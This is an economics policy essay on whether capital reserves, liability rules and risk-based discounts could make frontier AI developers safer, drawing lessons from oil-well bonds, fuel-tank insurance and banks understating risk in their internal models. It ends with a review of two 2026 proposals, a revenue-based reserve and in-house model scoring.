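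Some precautions limit the size of a disaster instead of making it less likely, such as a way to shut down a runaway agent sooner. Suppose one cuts the harm from $200 billion to $100 billion and leaves the chance at 1%. It prevents the same $1 billion of expected harm, but either disaster would ruin a developer with $30 billion, so the owners gain nothing from the precaution. It would be worth $0.6 billion to them only if they had at least $160 billion at stake. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) reworks Shavell's model for precautions of this kind and finds that the best policy can be to ban judgment-proof parties completely.

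### Who could claim on the reserve

The threat of losing $30 billion deters the owners only because somebody could take the money from them. If nobody can claim on a reserve, it is just a low-yielding investment.

If victims have only a 50% chance of winning in court, no stake is large enough to justify the precaution for the owners. Even with the full $200 billion at risk, it would save them $0.5 billion a year and cost them $0.6 billion. In this example, a larger stake can make the precaution worthwhile only if victims have at least a 60% chance of winning. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks developers are unlikely to be held liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it would be hard to show who caused them.

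A negligence rule would halve the stake needed, to $60 billion. If courts treat the precaution as the minimum of reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a disaster, so taking it removes the owners' whole 1% risk of ruin. This works only if the developer expects courts to know which precautions were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

| | Stake needed without a discount | Discount needed with a stake of $30bn |
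|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, precaution halves the chance | $120bn | $9bn |
| Negligence, precaution counts as reasonable care | $60bn | $6bn |
| Strict liability, precaution halves the harm | $160bn | $12bn |
| Strict liability, victims have a 50% chance of winning | No stake is enough | $10.5bn |
| No liability | No stake is enough | $12bn |

A safety discount can work without liability, since the developer pays for holding the reserve every year whether or not anything goes wrong. Alternatively, the state could claim the reserve, much as it can use an oil company's bond to clean up an abandoned well. It would then need a clear rule about which events cause the developer to forfeit the money.

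### Whether holding a reserve costs anything

A discount benefits a developer only if reserves are costly to hold. Economists have long debated the similar question of whether equity costs banks more than debt.

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958) that under ideal conditions, with no taxes or bankruptcy costs and equally informed investors, a firm's mix of debt and equity does not affect its overall cost of funding. For example, a bank might earn 6 a year on assets of 100. If it has borrowed 90 at 5%, lenders get 4.5 and the owners get 1.5 on their 10, a return of 15%. If it has borrowed 80 at the same rate, lenders get 4 and the owners get 2 on their 20, a return of 10%. The funding costs 6 in both cases, and the owners accept the lower return in the second because the same loss would take a smaller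 share of their money.

Admati and Hellwig accept that debt is cheaper for banks than equity, but they attribute much of the difference to tax breaks for interest and to lenders' expectation of a government rescue. Taxpayers fund both advantages, so losing them raises a bank's costs without raising those of society as a whole. Deterrence depends on the cost to the firm, whether or not society bears it too.

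A developer that borrows little has hardly any debt to replace with equity, so the dispute about banks matters less to it than the cost of holding bonds. But the same logic applies to holding bonds. Suppose investors want a 14% return from a pure AI business, and government bonds yield 4%. A company with half its value in AI and half in bonds should have to offer investors only 9%. Shareholders who want more risk can sell government bonds of their own and buy more of the company. On this reasoning, the reserve costs the owners nothing, so a supervisor's discount would not benefit them.

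The 5% in the example therefore has to come from differences between real markets and the ideal. The company pays tax on the bonds' interest before its shareholders receive any of it. Investors who know less than the managers may offer a low price for new shares, and founders who sell shares give up some control. A company that can't raise as much as it wants has to spend less on chips and researchers to hold the reserve. If these differences cost only 1% a year, the discount would have to be $45 billion, which is more than the hypothetical developer owns. At 8%, $5.6 billion would be enough.

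A developer that can raise money easily could put $120 billion at stake but might hardly notice the cost of a reserve, while one that is short of money would notice the cost but could not raise that much. The supervisor would have to estimate this cost for each company, and the estimate could be out of date within months if investors' mood changed. Charging developers that skip the precaution $0.45 billion a year would give the same incentive as the $9 billion discount without this uncertainty, but it would leave no reserve for victims.

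### What developers could pay

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours a carefully designed insurance mandate, doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. Trout tests this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so each could clearly have paid that amount.

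The start-ups were in a weaker position. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, was about $2 billion. Trout thought many start-ups would go bankrupt, but that Anthropic and OpenAI might raise the money from investors, who valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at about $300 billion.

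OpenAI's revenue and losses have both grown sharply since then. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Trout had cited a projection that it might lose $14 billion in the whole year. Fortune put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026).

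In November 2026, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Selling shares to the public would give Anthropic many more investors to turn to after an accident. Anthropic's revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's. An earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to Axios (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026).

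A liability of $20 billion would equal about five months of OpenAI's revenue. The company has no profits to pay it from, so victims would still depend on investors' willingness to put in more money. Trout's conclusion that the largest developers could pay is sound for $20 billion, but that figure reflects insurers' capacity, not the harm AI could do. Against $200 billion of harm, OpenAI and Anthropic could well be judgment-proof, and even a company with net assets of $200 billion might struggle to turn them into cash.

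### The race for market share

Trout's deeper objection is that developers have stronger motives than protecting their assets. Trout's gut feeling is that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident.

An argument about competition supports the intuition. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which implies they expected a very large market. OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2024 than it earned. The heads of the leading companies have said publicly that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, could transform civilisation or destroy it. Trout assumes that they mean it, in which case an executive who thinks the winner of the race will decide humanity's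 future won't slow down to protect $20 billion.

Competition encourages some safety work, since a developer that stops its chatbot from making up facts will win customers. Research on rare catastrophes does not reliably bring such an advantage, and any benefit may come too late for a start-up that must show rapid growth. As evidence that companies neglect this work, Trout cites reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. An asset requirement would not change the advantages of moving first.

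A flat requirement could even lead a developer to take less care. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm's owners also want it to survive, because they would lose its future profits if it failed. If an accident is the main threat to its survival, the firm may take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than a firm that is merely judgment-proof. Studies have found that firms with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. Evans and Gilpatric favour minimum asset requirements for such firms. Trout replies that a higher minimum brings a struggling firm closer to closure, because it must meet another condition with the same money. A company with OpenAI's losses could be in this position if investors lost confidence.

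Shavell's model partly supports Trout's guess about the executives. In the $200 billion example, a stake of $20 billion or $80 billion is too small to make the owners take more care, since they would need to have $120 billion at stake. The model would predict a change only at sums larger than those in the thought experiment.

But assets understate what the owners of a highly valued company could lose. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $300 billion, the precaution is worth $1.5 billion a year to its owners and costs only $0.6 billion, so they should take it even without a requirement. If such companies skip precautions like this, it cannot be because their owners have too little to lose. This supports Trout's view that the race matters more.

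Suppose longer testing delays each year's new model, costing the company 1% of its value, or $3 billion, in lost market share. The precaution now costs $3.6 billion and is worth $1.5 billion to the owners, so they refuse it. At a holding cost of 5%, the supervisor would need to offer a discount of $42 billion to persuade them. The delay costs society much less than it costs the company, because the customers it loses mostly go to rivals. If every rival had to test for as long, none would lose market share to the others, and the company would again take the precaution unprompted. A charge that leaves out some of the main competitors can only slightly offset the pressure to race.

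In Trout's thought experiment, Altman and Musk would have to hold the same cash whatever they did, so it does not test a safety discount. It also treats the cash as a precaution against accidents, but the more immediate effect would be that they could not spend it. At the rate of its third-quarter losses, OpenAI could keep going for about 22 months on $80 billion, and for about two and a half months on a $9 billion discount. Executives who believe the race will decide everything should want that money for chips, which would give them a reason to earn the discount. This effect would largely disappear if investors supplied another $80 billion. If they did not, a flat reserve might slow the company down without making it more careful.

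### Texas oil wells and Michigan fuel tanks

Economists have studied the effects of financial requirements in industries full of small firms that could not pay for the damage they might do. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to obtain bonds, a form of insurance against environmental damage that a producer fails to pay for. From March 2002, the general requirement applied to each producer when it renewed its yearly licence, in a month assigned by the state regulator. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare the output of producers already subject to the rule with that of producers not yet subject to it. He measured the law's other effects mainly by comparing outcomes before and after the change.

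Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 14.9% of established producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9.2% the year before. Among the smallest fifth, the share rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. Departing producers left behind about 16 unplugged "orphan" wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23% per lease. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

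Only part of this improvement came from producers taking more care. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), many small drillers cut production and those with the worst environmental records left, so production moved to larger, more law-abiding companies. This is the exclusion effect in Shavell's model. The bond was also cheaper for companies with good safety records. Boomhower's results do not show how much each effect contributed.

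Four-fifths of the Texas producers had yearly revenue below about $1 million, and OpenAI's is nearly 50,000 times that. Violations by the largest producers did not change noticeably after the law. Those producers could presumably already pay for the damage they were likely to do, as Alphabet could pay for a $20 billion harm. A start-up with $30 billion could not fully pay for a $200 billion harm, so it resembles the small producers, and the Texas results may be relevant to it despite its size. The exclusion effect is harder to apply to AI. Texas had thousands of producers, and safer ones could take over the wells of those that left. There are only a few frontier developers, so pushing one out would make the market much more concentrated, and the remaining developers might not be safer.

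Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations provide clearer evidence that rewarding precautions works. Michigan ended a state programme that had paid for cleaning up leaks, and tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged according to risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimates that the change made costly leaks more than 20% less frequent, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saving more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks because doing so could save them money before an accident happened.

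This supports a discount, but under conditions that frontier AI lacks. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* puts the average cleanup cost at $125,000 and cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate of 6,300 new leaks a year. Insurers could use the record of these leaks to learn which tanks tend to leak. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and a developer's safety depends on much more than the condition of a piece of equipment.

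The oil industry also shows how firms can escape a requirement. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes large companies selling ageing wells to successively smaller ones. The last owners have little reason to seal the wells because the bonds they would get back are tiny, and many go bankrupt and leave the government to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, studies such sales in four states from 1992 to 2023. According to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells are 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than wells that stayed with their operator.

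A developer could do something similar by moving its riskiest models into a subsidiary with few assets. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February, according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (International Business Times UK, November 2026). A parent company does not normally have to pay a subsidiary's debts, so victims may be unable to claim on the wealth of the whole group. Unless the requirement applied to the whole group, owners could put less of their own money at risk without making any model safer.

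## What goes wrong when capital depends on measured risk

A developer could also cut its capital requirement by looking safer than it is. In the example of the $200 billion harm, a precaution costing $0.6 billion a year earned the owners a discount worth $0.45 billion. If they persuaded the supervisor that they had taken the precaution when they hadn't, they would get the same discount and spend almost nothing.

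Banks that use their own risk models are in much the same position, because they know more about their borrowers than the supervisor does and a lower estimate of risk reduces the capital they must hold. They can get a lower estimate without lying. Suppose a bank has five defensible models of the same borrowers, which give yearly default rates of 0.8%, 1%, 1.2%, 1.5% and 2%. The average is 1.3%, but the bank can submit the model that gives 0.8% and justify every step of it to an inspector. Beyer and Kund cite a theoretical paper by Leitner and Yilmaz in which banks do roughly this, showing the supervisor a model that gives low risk weights but doesn't look odd enough to prompt a closer inspection.

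A bank gains most from lowering its estimate of default risk when the borrower already looks safe, because the Basel formula is steepest at low default rates. In an example from Behn, Haselmann and Vig's 2015 draft of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, lowering a borrower's estimated default rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, compared with only 8 points for a reduction from 3% to 2.5%.

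### Low estimates from banks' own models

Germany offered an unusually clean test. The 45 German banks that adopted their own credit models after 2007 moved their loans to the models one portfolio at a time, usually within five years. During the transition, each bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans and on fixed weights for others, but it reported a default estimate for both kinds. A company that borrowed from two of these banks might be in a modelled portfolio at one and a fixed-weight portfolio at the other, while both banks estimated its chance of defaulting within a year.

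*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared such estimates from 2008 to 2012 using a central-bank register of loans of at least €1.5 million. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where the capital requirement depended on it. This reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The modelled estimates were also lower than actual default rates. They averaged 1.8%, according to the 2015 draft, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. The German economy both slumped and recovered in that period, so one bad year cannot explain the gap. If the banks had used actual default rates, their modelled loans would have required €34.7 billion (76%) more capital. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on the fixed-weight ones, which suggests they knew the loans were risky.

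Behn and colleagues found that default estimates for existing loans didn't noticeably change when the loans moved to the new system. But in 2010, models underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. The paper likens this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it, and does not accuse the banks of fraud. Presumably banks, or their loan officers, found more borrowers who scored better in the model than they should have, so an inspector would find no falsified numbers in the banks' files.

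The incentive to underestimate risk is strongest for banks that are short of capital, and several studies find that these banks report the lowest estimates. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examines 14,870 large US loans, each made jointly by several banks, using quarterly estimates from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. The study compares different banks' estimates for the same borrower on the same date. Banks with less capital reported default rates up to one percentage point lower. The paper puts the possible effect on a typical loan's risk-weighted assets at 33%, though Plosser and Santos's slides on the same sample give a maximum of 20%. The bias was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders have little information to challenge an estimate.

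Some disagreement between banks about risk is honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks estimated very different default rates for the same loans, but only a few were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute part of the disagreement to differences in banks' models and private information. If one bank's estimate is lower than the others', a supervisor can't tell from that alone whether the bank is gaming the rules, is badly informed or knows something the others don't.

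Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tried to separate these explanations across 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. Once a bank had approval to use its own models, its risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%. That raised its reported capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without a cent of new capital. The fall could have had an innocent cause, and the paper considers three:

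- Banks might have moved into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche allowed for the mix of loans, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but few banks reported the mix and the sample shrank to 148 observations. Among weakly capitalised banks the fall remained.
- The old weights might have been too high, and the models more accurate. But reported risk ought to rise before a bank fails. It did at banks on the old weights, whereas at weakly capitalised banks with their own models it fell.
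- The models might have been wrong by accident. In that case stricter oversight should have made little difference, yet reported risk fell less in countries with strong external audits, and more where one supervisor had many model-using banks to watch.

Weakly capitalised banks did not end up with more bad loans on their books after approval, which also counts against accidental error. But Mariathasan and Merrouche concede that weak banks may be slower to admit that a loan has gone bad. All their evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe a bank's motives, but there is no obvious reason why honest errors would vary with a bank's need for capital.

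### Trading models and late penalties

Trading models should be harder to manipulate, because supervisors can check value-at-risk figures against each day's result. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses these figures from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions (days when the loss exceeds the value-at-risk figure) a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54.

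When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions (losses larger than its reported risk figure) in the next quarter. A bank with less capital might take more or less risk, but an honest figure would reflect that change and should be exceeded just as often. The comparison also accounts for each bank's usual accuracy and for turmoil that hit all banks in the same quarter. The figures were least reliable when supervisors most needed them, because the link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

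Higher multipliers for repeated exceptions did not prevent under-reporting, which Begley and colleagues attribute to timing. A bank that under-reports its risk saves capital immediately and may face a higher multiplier only some quarters later, if the markets expose it at all. A bank that is desperate for capital now benefits from that delay. Banks just over the line of five exceptions a year went on to have almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. They were already under closer scrutiny, so one more exception mattered less to them.

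In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova studied how banks get the lower figures. Supervisors leave several modelling choices to the banks. Among 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019, reported risk was about 50% higher when banks used more than the minimum history of market prices, and about 10% higher when they simulated random market movements instead of replaying past ones. Banks with little equity were roughly 30% less likely to make these cautious choices. Outside turbulent periods, the less cautious methods did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the daily test mostly failed to catch them. The 2026 version adds that banks that replayed past market movements had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

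Plosser and Santos conclude from the economics of self-reporting that the expected penalty for a low risk estimate has to exceed what the bank saves by it. If supervisors catch one case in three, the penalty must be more than three times the saving. A limitation adds no penalty, so it falls well short of that.

JPMorgan is the best-known case of a bank changing its risk model at a convenient moment. In early 2012 its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies default. These positions had pushed the office's value-at-risk over its limit. At the end of January the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the figure, bringing the office back within its limit, and the office kept adding to the positions. The bank returned to the old model in May, by which time one of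 its traders had become known as the "London Whale". Begley and colleagues put the eventual loss at about $6.2 billion.

The office had a respectable argument for the change, since it believed that the old model overstated the risk. Such cases are hard to police because a supervisor can't forbid firms to improve their models, and an improvement that lowers the requirement looks the same on paper as a manipulation. A partial safeguard is to run the old and new calculations side by side for a time. US banks had to do this before they could use their own credit models to set capital, and the old rules still applied until the regulator approved the switch.

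### Official weights that were wrong

Having officials estimate risk instead of banks doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Two of the most expensive errors in bank capital rules were in risk weights that officials had set.

Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled mortgages into pools and sold claims on them in slices. Owners of the top slices were paid first, so rating agencies usually gave those slices their highest grades. Under the US Recourse Rule of 2001, slices rated AAA or AA had a risk weight of 20%, compared with 50% for an ordinary mortgage. At the minimum capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, banks needed $4 of capital for $100 of mortgages but $1.60 for $100 of top-rated slices. A 2% fall in the slices' value would therefore exceed the capital held against them.

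According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, the rule led banks that bundled mortgages into securities to create and keep more slices with high ratings, some of which the crisis wiped out. Banks that held more of these slices saw their risk of default rise more. The centre also cites studies that found that every bank in distress during the crisis had met its capital requirements.

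Basel I allowed a risk weight of zero for the government debt of any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and EU rules kept that weight for member states' debt in their own currency. Under the risk-weighted rules, a bank therefore needed no capital against either Greek or German government bonds. In March 2012 Greece's private creditors accepted a cut of 53.5% in the face value of their bonds. A bank with €1 billion of them lost more than €500 million on an asset that the rules had treated as riskless. Governments had an interest in keeping the weight at zero because it made banks more willing to lend to them.

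Banks can exploit a risk weight even when it is right on average. Santos and co-authors (2018) studied rules that tie capital to credit ratings. Two loans with the same rating require the same capital, but one may be much more likely to fail in a general slump and therefore pay more interest. Banks with less capital tended to choose these loans, which are worse for society than others with the same rating because they go bad when other banks are also in trouble.

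### When many firms rely on the same measure

Suppose ten banks each hold the same bond and must keep their value-at-risk at or below 10. Investors become nervous, the bond's price swings twice as widely as before, and every bank's value-at-risk rises from 10 to 20. To get back to the limit, each must sell half its holding. One bank could easily sell to the other nine, but when all ten sell, there are few buyers. The price falls further and swings more widely, which raises value-at-risk again and forces the banks to sell more. Their combined sales cause the losses that the limit was supposed to guard against, even though each bank followed a reasonable rule.

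Jón Daníelsson and co-authors analysed this kind of spiral in 2004. Beyer and Kund cite them on the danger of "group think" when strict rules make all banks value assets alike. The evidence on manipulation supports strict rules, because a bank free to choose its model can pick one that understates its risk. But if the supervisor imposes one model on every bank, they will all miss the same risks. Banks may also converge on similar models without being told to. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks' trading models had grown more alike over the years, which leaves the whole system exposed to whatever the popular model overlooks. A single safety test that set the charge for every frontier developer would have the same weakness.

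### Floors and leverage ratios

After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited what banks could gain from them. *Variability in risk-weighted assets* (Bastos e Santos, Esho and colleagues, 2020) lists the models' excessive variation among the weaknesses the crisis exposed. The main fix is the output floor, which the Committee set in 2017 at 72.5% of the standard calculation.

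The hypothetical bank has business loans of 80 and total assets of 100. On standard weights its risk-weighted assets are 80, so the floor is 58 and its capital requirement cannot fall below 4.64. The last column replaces the floor with a 4% leverage ratio, the US minimum, and ignores differences in what counts as capital under each rule.

| Default rate the bank reports | Capital on its own model | With the 72.5% floor | With a 4% leverage ratio |
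|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.01 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| 1.0% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.5% | 3.96 | 4.64 | 4.00 |
| 0.2% | 2.50 | 4.64 | 4.00 |

If the true rate is 1.5%, the bank can report anything down to about 0.7% before the floor has any effect. The floor stops the most extreme estimates but still allows an error as large as the one Behn and colleagues found. It also applies to the bank's total, so it may not catch a very low figure for one portfolio if the others are high. Because the floor is set at 72.5% of the standard weights, any mistakes in those weights carry over to it. A government bond with a standard weight of zero, for example, adds nothing to the floor.

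The EU is phasing in its floor, which began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, though concessions for some loans last longer. At 55%, the hypothetical bank could report a default rate of 0.5% without being affected by the floor. The UK's version is due to start in January 2027 and to be complete in 2030. The largest US banks already have to meet the requirement on standard weights as well as on their own models, which works like a floor of 100%. Mariathasan and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 to drop internal models for credit and operational risk. The new US proposal of March 2026 still had no start date.

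A leverage ratio of 4% would have required $4 of capital against $100 of top-rated mortgage slices instead of $1.60, and €40 million against €1 billion of Greek bonds instead of nothing. The Greek bonds still lost far more than that. A leverage ratio also gives banks a reason to prefer riskier assets. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* accepts this objection to using a leverage ratio alone, but defends using one alongside risk weights as a check on the models.

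Banks can manipulate the leverage ratio too, by increasing the capital they report. After the EBA told large European banks to raise their capital ratios in 2011, many increased their official capital by reducing the deductions they had to make from it, with no matching rise in shareholders' equity. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* documents this practice, finds that it varied a lot between countries, and suggests that national authorities let their own banks do it.

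Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Under the revised Basel standards, banks that use models must publish the standard calculation next to their own, so that investors can see how much the models reduce their capital requirements. Disclosure costs little, but it works only if investors care. GlobalCapital notes that investors showed little interest in simple leverage ratios before the crisis, even though anyone could have worked them out from the total assets and tangible equity that banks were already publishing.

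### How simple should the rule be?

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simplicity in 2012. Basel I had five risk weights, while Basel II had about 200,000 risk categories by Haldane's count, cited by Mariathasan and Merrouche. Haldane and Madouros argued that such complex rules need more data than anyone has. A formula fitted to a short period of history may describe that period closely and still predict the next crisis badly, whereas a rough rule has fewer parts that can be wrong. They wanted regulators to rely more on simple measures such as the leverage ratio. *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management*, a blog post from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, goes further and argues that the Basel Committee should move away from risk-based measures entirely.

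The record of bank failures only partly supports them. *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, the 2012 version of Mariathasan and Merrouche's study, compared how well the risk-weighted ratio and the leverage ratio had predicted which banks would fail between 2007 and 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio did better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio did better when it was high. Supervisors mostly want capital for crises, which favours the leverage ratio. But that ratio predicted well while few banks were trying to satisfy it, and it might work less well as the main rule, for the same reason that the models did.

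Defenders of internal models reply that the models have benefits that the studies of manipulation don't measure. A bank has to collect years of consistent data on its borrowers before it can use a model. Beyer and Kund cite a 2023 paper by Bruno and co-authors, which found that banks relying more on models are less opaque because their data and disclosures are better. Beyer and Kund also warn that much of the evidence on manipulation comes from before Basel III. That is a fair point about the size of the effects, but the incentive remains, and the study by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova runs to 2019.

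The strongest argument for measuring risk is that a rule that ignores risk doesn't reward anyone for being safer. When German banks adopted models, they expanded lending most to companies with low estimated default rates, as the reform intended, but those were also the loans whose risk they understated most. In the table, the floor treats a bank that reports 0.5% and one that reports 0.2% alike. This removes the second bank's gain from lying if its report is false, but it also removes its reward for being safer if the report is true. A supervisor who needs the floor is assumed to be unable to tell whether the bank is lying.

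The same holds for a developer's safety discount. Suppose the supervisor in the $200 billion example distrusts its own measure of safety and copies the Basel floor, so that the required reserve can't fall below 72.5% of $15 billion, or about $10.9 billion. A developer that fakes the precaution now saves $0.21 billion a year instead of $0.45 billion. But a developer that really takes it gains only $0.36 billion, including the lower risk of ruin, and still pays $0.6 billion, so an honest developer has no financial reason to take it. To restore the full $9 billion discount while keeping the floor, the supervisor would have to start from a reserve of about $33 billion, which is more than the $30 billion the developer owns.

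## Proposed capital and buffer rules for AI developers

A reserve that shrinks as a developer becomes safer requires a measure of the developer's safety. Few people have tried to define one for AI, and only two proposals, both from 2026, are detailed enough to work through with numbers. Neither has been tried in practice. Peter Chatwell, a former investment-bank trader who now researches how to make AI systems explainable, would require a reserve that depends on a developer's revenue and on how far its models can be verified. Pranav Mehta, of the research organisation MATS, would score the models that developers use in-house and restrict those that score badly.

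### A reserve set as a share of revenue

Chatwell, who published his proposal in July 2026, compares frontier developers to bank trading desks before the 2008 crisis, which took large risks under weak supervision. Developers do employ researchers to make their models behave as intended. But they pay these researchers partly in company stock, so the people checking the risk gain from the growth that creates it. Chatwell wants pressure from outside, and suggests these rates as an illustration:

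| Kind of model | Evidence of safety | Outputs that can be proved correct | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with bounded outputs | Formal verification of the bounds | Over 80% | 1–3% |
| General, audited | Standard tests passed, thorough attacks by outside experts | Some | 5–10% |
| Highly capable black box | Reasoning that nobody can verify, ability to act autonomously | Few or none | 20–35% or more |

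Token revenue is what customers pay for a model's output, which developers bill in tokens, or fragments of words. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The sum Chatwell would require is a reserve, though he calls it capital.

At OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the top rate would require a reserve of $10 billion to $17.5 billion and the middle rate $2.5 billion to $5 billion, assuming that all the revenue counts. Outside experts test OpenAI's models before release, as the middle row requires, but the models also act autonomously and nobody can verify their reasoning, which fits the bottom row, where the top rate applies. The table therefore supports either rate, and a supervisor would have to choose between reserves that could differ by up to $15 billion.

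The gap between Chatwell's rates would reward safety. A company that moved from the middle of the top band to the middle of the one below would free $10 billion, slightly more than the minimum discount needed to pay for the precaution in the example of a $200 billion harm. The rates are therefore large enough to matter. A company that went only from 20% to 10% would free $5 billion, which would not have been enough to pay for that precaution.

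Chatwell expects the reserve for an opaque model to grow faster than the company's revenue can make up for. With fixed percentages, the reserve would grow at the same rate as revenue unless the supervisor raised the percentages. It would still burden a fast-growing company, because each extra dollar of yearly revenue would tie up another 20 to 35 cents. Revenue is also a poor measure of exposure. If a developer halves its prices and its customers use the model twice as much, the model has twice as many chances to do harm, but the reserve stays the same.

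Chatwell prefers a reserve to insurance because he thinks insurance pays for losses after the event, while a reserve puts a cost on risk beforehand. He argues that insurers could adjust their premiums as the risk changed only if they could trade that risk in a derivatives market, and he doubts that anyone would want to sell protection there. He adds that he may be missing half the picture. The first part of his argument is weak, since insurers can change a premium whenever a policy is renewed, and Michigan's petrol stations replaced leaky tanks because their insurers charged for risk in advance. His doubt about who would take on the risk is more serious. It has led others to propose catastrophe bonds for AI, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* models on the bonds that pay out after hurricanes.

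An early reader objected that banks hold capital because their lending exposes the economy directly to financial losses. AI developers do not lend, and the people most worried about AI fear extinction and lost livelihoods more than financial losses. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that money is what policymakers can control, and perhaps their only means of pressure. He had considered fining developers for harmful models instead, but thought they would not put money aside for future fines because that would lower their return on equity.

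The reply is reasonable as far as deterrence goes, since a reserve can make recklessness expensive even when money cannot repair the harm. But the reserve's size cannot be calculated from the harm, because no sum corresponds to extinction, and Chatwell does not say where his percentages come from. He also suggests charging the companies that use AI, so that developers would have to compete on safety to win their business. That could work for a chatbot that misleads a bank's customers, but it would do nothing about harm that starts inside the developer.

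### Scores for models used in-house

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes rules for models that developers use for their own research, testing and production. These models are often more capable than any on sale, but most regulation applies only once a product reaches the market. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to groups of specialists with response plans ready. Three scores would then determine how tightly the developer must control each model.

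Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous model in the industry. R is the model's reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. It equals 1 for the most widely deployed model.

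Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its faults:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

An hour of testing counts in full only if the tester is fully independent of the developer and can examine the model's internals. Testers who can only send the model questions get an access weight of 0.2.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) is a number from 0 to 1, with no formula for calculating it. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations.

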